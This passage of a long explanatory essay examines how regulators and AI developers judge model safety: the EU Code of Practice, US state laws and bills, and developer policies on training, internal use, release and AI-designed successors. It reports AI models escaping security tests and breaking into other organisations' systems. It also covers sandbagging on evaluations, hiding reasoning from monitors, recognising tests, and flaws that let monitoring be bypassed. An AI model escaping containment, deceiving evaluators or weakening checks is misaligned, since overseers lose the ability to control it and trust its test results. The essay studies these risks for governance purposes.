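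This threshold is very high. Computation is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of training data, so if the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the second company would have to train the whole model on about 5 trillion more. Kutasov and colleagues changed a model's behaviour greatly with less than a millionth of that much data, and a narrow fine-tune can also make a model worse. The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

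The rule is easier to defend as a way of dividing responsibility. According to the guidelines, the original company can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so its assessment has to cover the models that other people could make by fine-tuning its own.

### What does the Code of Practice require?

The EU AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risks to assess and reduce those risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed steps for doing so. The Code is voluntary, but following it is a straightforward way to show compliance. Companies that don't follow it must explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to test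 their models.

A company that signs the Code writes a *framework* for managing risk across all its models. In the framework, the company sets measurable levels of risk, called tiers, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. The company must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, which may be while the model is still in training.

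Every 12 months, the company reviews whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think that the framework no longer works. One of the Code's examples is a change in model development that could foreseeably make a model's risks unacceptable. A new training method can therefore trigger a review before anyone has seen a dangerous model.

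The company also writes a *Model Report* for each model, which includes:

- how the company trained the model, and how its method and data differ from those of its other models
- why the risks are acceptable, and what would make that justification fail
- the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- any available reports from outside evaluators
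- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

Under the Code, a company may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. But the company chooses its own criteria, and it may express a risk as a probability or simply as "moderate". The Code sets no numerical limit like the one in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case.

The Code's testing requirements are more demanding. Companies must use methods that reduce the chance of a model deceiving its testers, and must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a relevant attacker would. But the Code does not require them to train a second model by the same method, so a Model Report could satisfy every requirement without any estimate of how often the method produces dangerous models.

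Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or the company searched early and couldn't find qualified evaluators. In the second case, the company has to allow for the extra uncertainty.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If it thinks the company is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The interim report must still include the justification for release, but the AI Office might not see the full test results until three weeks after people start using the model.

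When a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the justification, it must reassess the risks and update the report before releasing the change. Training the model further after release or giving it new tools could have this effect. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, unless one of several exceptions applies.

The AI Office may struggle to read all these reports closely. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the people who led the drafting said they had expected 5 to 15 companies to be covered. They warned that hundreds of models might meet the computation threshold within a few years, and supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

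### When can evidence about one model serve for another?

The Code lets a company do less for a model that resembles one already judged safe enough. It has no separate rule for derived models. A company's own fine-tuned version usually counts as part of the original model, and any other model must pass the general test of being "similarly safe or safer".

The comparison concerns one systemic risk at a time, such as help with biological weapons. It is also between single versions, even though the Code usually treats a model as a family. According to Samwald and colleagues, the earlier model can serve as a *safe reference model* if it meets all three of these conditions:

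1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the full assessment, the company found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. It also assumes it for another company's model if the company has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
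3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if:

1. After identifying the new model's risks, the company doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
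3. There are no known differences between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

The company must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The Future of Life Institute's online copy words the last two conditions slightly differently and specifies that the benchmarks should measure both general and risk-specific abilities.

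A model that qualifies doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk, either before release or as part of later monitoring. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the company can skip the six-monthly updates. The company doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, but it still has to give the AI Office the report and justify using the exemption. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

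A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described the clause as broad and said it helps keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. This is sensible where the main danger is misuse, because a model that does no better than its predecessor on tests of biology or hacking is unlikely to be much more useful to an attacker.

The clause protects less well against a model that might deceive people or resist control, because ability benchmarks don't measure what a model is inclined to do. Suppose a company retrains an assessed model with a new random seed. The two models would probably have similar scores, and the company might know of no important difference between them. The new model could then qualify, even though Schreiber and Goldstein found that changing the seed could turn a passing model into a misaligned one. For this kind of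 risk, the clause relies on the training method being stable but doesn't require the company to show that it is.

The Code seems to prevent a gradual decline in safety over many versions. A new reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption has skipped part of it. Developers would therefore need to compare each new version with a fully assessed model, not just with the previous version. Models released before July 2025 are a gap in this protection, since they can serve as references without having gone through the Code's assessment.

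### Who checks high-risk systems?

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who can get a loan. These rules cover the system as built for a particular purpose, not just the model inside it.

These requirements don't apply yet because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products covered by certain EU product-safety laws.

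The Act provides two ways to show that a stand-alone system complies. Under *internal control*, the company does the checking. The European Union's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024) requires it to confirm three things:

1. Its quality management system, the set of procedures it uses to develop and test AI, meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documents show that this particular system meets the Act's safety requirements.
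3. The way it developed the system, and the way it will monitor it after sale, match those documents.

The last check tests whether the company built the system using the process its evidence describes. Without this check, a company could have excellent procedures and detailed documents but have built the system some other way.

The alternative is an assessment by a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to check products. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, this body examines the quality management system and the technical documents, then continues to monitor the quality management system. Both routes therefore cover the process and the product, and differ mainly in who does the checking.

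Most stand-alone systems will never go through the outside check. For seven of the eight groups of uses, including employment and education, the European Union (2024) prescribes internal control, in which the company checks its own system. The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows that companies can choose between the two routes only for the eighth group, biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, and only if they have applied the official technical standards or specifications. Internal control saves time and money, but the company judging the system has a commercial interest in the result.

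### What do the American state laws require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. Illinois's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

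According to DLA Piper (2026), all three laws require developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also publish transparency reports, and send state officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The framework is evidence about a company's process, while the transparency reports concern particular models.

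Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that Illinois requires a transparency report from developers before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The report includes basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, large developers must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and describe outside evaluators' involvement.

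These reports make a developer's claims public, so researchers and journalists can challenge them. But a developer can publish its report and deploy the model on the same day, leaving no time for anyone to find a mistake before deployment. If an official finds a breach, the remedy comes after deployment. Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois and New York laws, and that only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under that state's law.

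Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits. Large developers must be audited every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The law also sets detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

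*Show Your Work*, by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditor checks only whether a developer complied with its own published framework, not what a model can do or whether its safeguards are good enough. The Center considers this modest requirement reasonable because experts still disagree about how to measure AI safety, but says it will work only if developers publish concrete frameworks.

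For example, an auditor could easily check a promise that two outside teams will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before it is released. A promise to carry out "appropriate testing" would be almost impossible to break. A developer that promises very little can therefore pass every audit, much as a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified.

Even a good annual audit is retrospective, and a developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits. Staff may notice a problem sooner, and may know things that no test of the finished model would reveal, such as how many failed models the company discarded before one passed. Illinois requires large developers to let employees report concerns anonymously and to send those employees monthly updates, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

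### What would the bills before Congress change?

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of AI models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

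Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene against a dangerous model but would set no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators could observe how a company trains and tests its models, so the government would have evidence about the process as well as the resulting models. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect other people, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

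Reason reported in November 2026 that a fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. Under such a ban, legality depends on whether a system belongs to the banned class, so evidence that a particular system is safe wouldn't make it legal.

### Should the law judge the process or the model?

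The best argument for regulating the process is that regulation can begin before there is a model to test. A model could help someone steal its weights or sabotage research while its developer is still training it or using it internally, and a rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent that. The framework the EU requires can be due during training, and the Code also requires developers to judge the risks acceptable before continuing development.

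One set of process rules can also cover many versions. If a developer updates a model every week, an official can't examine each update in depth but can check whether the developer has a reliable way of testing them. Inspecting the process may reveal problems that an official couldn't find by examining the finished model, such as repeated attempts to pass a test, missing records or safety staff whom managers ignored.

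A company can follow its process and still release a dangerous model. Training may go wrong in a way nobody anticipated, or the process may never have been good enough. This is especially likely when the company writes its own framework and the law requires only that the company follow it. A process can include a strict test of every model, but the protection then depends on that test and on who decides whether the model passed.

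When a regulator must approve each model, it examines the one that people will use, and the developer can't release that model until someone without a financial interest in the decision is satisfied. This gives the regulator a chance to catch an unusually bad model, even if the training method is sound.

Approval before release is most valuable when the release can't be undone. The EU Code expects a company to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Reports submitted on the day of release, or three weeks later, are little help in that case.

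The main drawback of reviewing every version is delay. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. A month has about 21 business days, so if a regulator took that long over each version, a developer with monthly updates would nearly always be waiting for a decision. The delay would also hold up fixes for dangerous flaws, unless the law had a faster route for them. Developers might respond by making fewer updates or describing large changes as small ones.

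An approval is also only as reliable as the evidence behind it. If a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, the results may mislead a government evaluator just as they misled the developer, and officials may then give the public more confidence in the model than the tests justify. Requiring evidence about the training method could help, but full-scale training is too expensive to repeat many times, so a regulator that demanded strong evidence of this kind might never approve anything.

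The cost of approval and how well it protects people would depend heavily on what the law counts as a new model. Under the EU's definition, one approval could cover everything a company developed from a single pre-training run. That would keep costs low, but a fine-tune that made the model dangerous might need no further approval. If every change to the weights counted as a new model, the regulator would catch more of these cases but could face thousands of applications a year. A rule like the "similarly safe or safer" test could exempt minor changes, but the comparison would need to cover how the two versions behave as well as what they can do.

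## Which claims do AI developers need for their own decisions?

Most AI laws apply around a model's release, but developers also have to decide whether to train a model, whether staff can use it, when to change it, and how much of its successor to let it design. Before a training run, they can only make claims about the method, but by release they have a finished model to test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment (use by staff) and external deployment. Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the model's safety and the safeguards around it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the policy in detail.

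### What can a developer claim before a training run?

Developers can't test a model before they train it, so they have to rely on evidence about the method, such as repeated small runs, or on a forecast of what the training run will produce. Forecasts matter because a model may need safeguards before anyone has confirmed how capable it is. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, even if the company doesn't plan to release it.

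In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet that threshold in cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) says the company paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A developer that waited for confirmation would have worked with such a model under weaker safeguards for those two weeks.

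To start a training run, a developer has to show that training won't do unacceptable harm, whatever model comes out. Good containment can support this claim for every model the method could produce, including dangerous ones. The developer doesn't have to show at this stage that the model will be safe to release.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models without internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models try to break out. A central system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

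Containment can fail too. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35-second limit starts when someone gives the order, so it doesn't cover the time people take to decide.

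OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a pre-trained model, so the developer can test the model at the outset and at every checkpoint. But each test covers only the model at that point, and the developer still needs a forecast for the next stretch of training. Shorter stretches are easier to forecast but require more tests. Pausing a ten-week run for a day of testing after each of the first nine weeks adds nine days.

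OpenAI describes full safety cases for training as something to aim for, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to predict. Developers' published policies also leave it unclear what evidence would stop a run, and a forecast of danger is of little use if it doesn't commit anyone to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Some have since revised their policies.

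### What does internal use require?

When OpenAI's staff start using a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Containment then provides less protection, so the developer needs a claim about this particular model with this access. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour. Some of these tests replay records of earlier coding sessions.

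Internal use can reveal failures that such tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that misbehaved on long tasks in ways the company's existing tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. A small trial like this is a good source of evidence as long as the developer can undo any harm that occurs.

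Developers use some models only internally. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers two unreleased models. One is somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and is only for internal use, so a rule that applied only at release would never cover it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight.

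Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report, combines class-level and instance-level evidence. One of its central claims is that unknown "severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in the models it covers. Roughly, this would mean that a model had seriously harmful aims in most situations and nobody had noticed. Four arguments support the claim:

| Evidence | Main subject | How likely it makes such misalignment |
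|---|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | A family of models | Unlikely |
| Experience with deliberately adversarial training processes | Training methods | Somewhat unlikely |
| The processes that produced the covered models | Training methods | Somewhat unlikely |
| Alignment assessment | The covered models | Unlikely |

None of the arguments is strong enough alone to justify "very unlikely", but together they could be if they don't all fail for the same reason. The first three would all be weakened if models' abilities and tendencies changed suddenly with scale, because evidence from earlier models and methods would be less relevant. Anthropic lists this as a limitation that might apply. It also says that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the fourth argument.

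The combined claim matters a lot because Anthropic judges its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has such aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of models have them and the safeguards would work 60% of the time. The chance that a model has such aims and the safeguards fail is then 0.4%. Raising the safeguards' success rate to 80% would lower that chance to 0.2%, while cutting the share of models with such aims to 0.1% would instead lower it to 0.04%.

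Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a similar structure. It starts with experience of earlier models and the incentives in training, then turns to an alignment assessment. It also argues that the model couldn't have undermined the assessment. Developers will find that claim harder to establish as models do more of the testing.

### What does release require?

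By release, the developer has a fixed model and can test it extensively. A developer that relied only on a claim about the training method would ignore the evidence most relevant to the release decision.

A release claim also has to cover the safeguards around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is available to everyone and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only approved users can access it directly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. Evidence about the weights can support both releases, but Anthropic needs separate evidence that each version's safeguards suit that version's users.

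Evidence about other models can still change a release claim. In the September system card, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes three such incidents, in which Anthropic models got onto the internet through misconfigured test systems and broke into other organisations' computers. A developer that considered only the new model's test results might not have changed its estimate.

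Before release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts its monitors raised while staff were using the model, according to 日本時事新聞. These alerts are useful because real work gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

### Does every update need a new claim?

Developers can save effort by assessing only what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment section of the latest Claude system card as a "delta", an update to an existing assessment. This approach is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound and the developer can detect any important change, but detecting small changes takes many tests.

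Suppose the old version of a model fails on 1% of tasks, and the developer wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new version fails on 1.5%. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 6,100 tests of each version. To notice an increase from one failure in 10,000 to two, it needs about 185,000 tests of each. With fewer tests, finding no difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. As with medical devices, the developer also needs a fixed minimum standard, so that many small declines can't add up.

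One assessment can sometimes cover a whole family of models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines a claim of this kind in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR explains that Anthropic argued that because one model could not easily do entry-level researchers' jobs, that model and all of Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of automating research and development. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models already did too well on most of the relevant tests for the scores to be informative.

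Developers can reasonably extend a claim to less capable models if it is about what a model can't do, but not if it is about a model's motives, because a less capable model could be more deceptive than a stronger one.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework includes external evaluations in its risk assessments "as appropriate", according to Charnock and colleagues. That is a statement about the company's procedure, and it leaves the company to decide when outsiders will test a model. Developers' other claims also vary widely in scope:

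| Document | Scope, in its own words | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on training | "any frontier reinforcement learning training run" | A procedure |
| OpenAI, on Astra | "the first model we are designating at this level" | One model |
| OpenAI, governance framework | "covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally" and some internal uses | A family |
| Anthropic, September system card | "two configurations" | One model with two sets of safeguards |
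| Anthropic, August risk report | "the specific training processes used to train the covered models" | A procedure, as evidence about a family |
| Google DeepMind, quoted by Charnock and colleagues | "external evaluations" | A procedure |

### What could outside evaluators see inside a company?

Outside evaluators usually test a model through a remote connection shortly before release. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed *embedded assessments*, in which evaluators would normally work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. They could examine:

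- training environments, the tasks and rewards that shape a model during reinforcement learning
- versions of the model from different stages of development, including those only staff use
- the controls and monitoring that apply to AI agents inside the company
- incident reports and records of what agents did
- what staff say in interviews and meetings.

Evaluators could check whether a model had become deceptive at any stage. They could also examine whether the developer's alignment techniques are likely to work on more capable models. They can't answer that second question by testing the finished model, because it is about a class of models.

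In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents. Changing a single setting made the system much less likely to monitor agents' activity. The system also missed work that agents had delegated to other agents. METR considered the first flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote test of the model would probably have missed it.

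METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out the second assessment at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. They couldn't question the model involved, and about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the records.

Embedded assessments also take up the time of a developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff, and few organisations are qualified to do them. Evaluators could leak trade secrets or take them to a competitor. They may also find problems that damage the developer's reputation or become evidence in court, a risk that a company avoids by refusing an assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, company-owned devices and a waiting period before evaluators can join a rival. They also recommend continuous assessments, with detailed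 public reports at least every three months, because monitoring systems change quickly.

The direct costs of embedded assessments are small compared with those of training a leading model, and the first trial found weaknesses. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Even with full access, evaluators won't be able to establish how often a method produces dangerous models, but they could count how many models the developer discarded before one passed.

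### What if an AI system trains its successor?

AI already does much of the work of building new models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code added to Anthropic's production software. The company's research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a threshold for much fuller automation. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research.

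Suppose an approved model designs a new training method, and that method produces the next model. The approval establishes something about the designer, but a well-intentioned designer can still make mistakes, and a dangerous one that passed its tests could make them deliberately. Even a small risk at each step adds up. If each safe model has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous successor, the chance that the chain has gone wrong grows as follows:

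| Generations | With no check | With a check that catches 90% of dangerous successors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |

These figures apply only if the risk and the quality of the check stay the same. A dangerous model that passes the check may design successors to share its aims and may weaken the checks on them, so later generations might not correct the error.

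A regulator or board could approve one process for producing many successors to an AI, which would avoid a delay at every generation. But if the AI can rewrite the process, the approval will soon describe a process that is no longer in use. The approval would therefore have to set rules the AI can't change, such as who may alter the training objective and which records the developer must keep. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to look for training data or processes that conflict with Claude's constitution.

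The main objection is that a new method could satisfy every rule and still produce a dangerous model in a way nobody anticipated. Developers also have trouble following their existing processes. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic screens training environments for incentives to seek power, but didn't catch every problematic environment before training on it. In 8% of training episodes, a separate error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. If AI systems changed the process faster than people could review it, such errors could affect several generations of models before anyone noticed.

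Developers could check every successor. A reliable check would make it unnecessary to trust the designer, just as reliably checking a compiler's output makes it unnecessary to trust an unproved compiler. It would also catch some failures that the rules for the process don't cover.

The objection is that no such check exists for alignment, and each generation may be better at defeating existing checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests when prompted to, even when monitors were looking for this. An AI designer that knew the tests could also train its successor to pass them, so developers would need to keep some tests secret. Each check would also delay the next generation.

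**A developer could also do both.** Rules for the process could make dangerous successors rarer, and checks could catch most of those that remained. This is the strongest option in principle, but it has the drawbacks of the other two, and if one AI designs both the training method and the tests, a single flaw could defeat both. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this stage might manipulate much of the evidence about their own safety. Its August risk report already includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may find mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence about whether Claude models are safe.

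At least some of the evidence therefore has to come from sources the AI doesn't control. People could write some of the tests, run them on computers the AI can't reach and give the results directly to embedded evaluators. An older model with a longer track record could help, though it might not understand newer models' more advanced work.

All of this takes time, and a developer that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Before going past each threshold, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards, starting with how well people can monitor a model. If such a rule applied to successors, it could stop the chain at agreed points while people examined both the process and the latest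 model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
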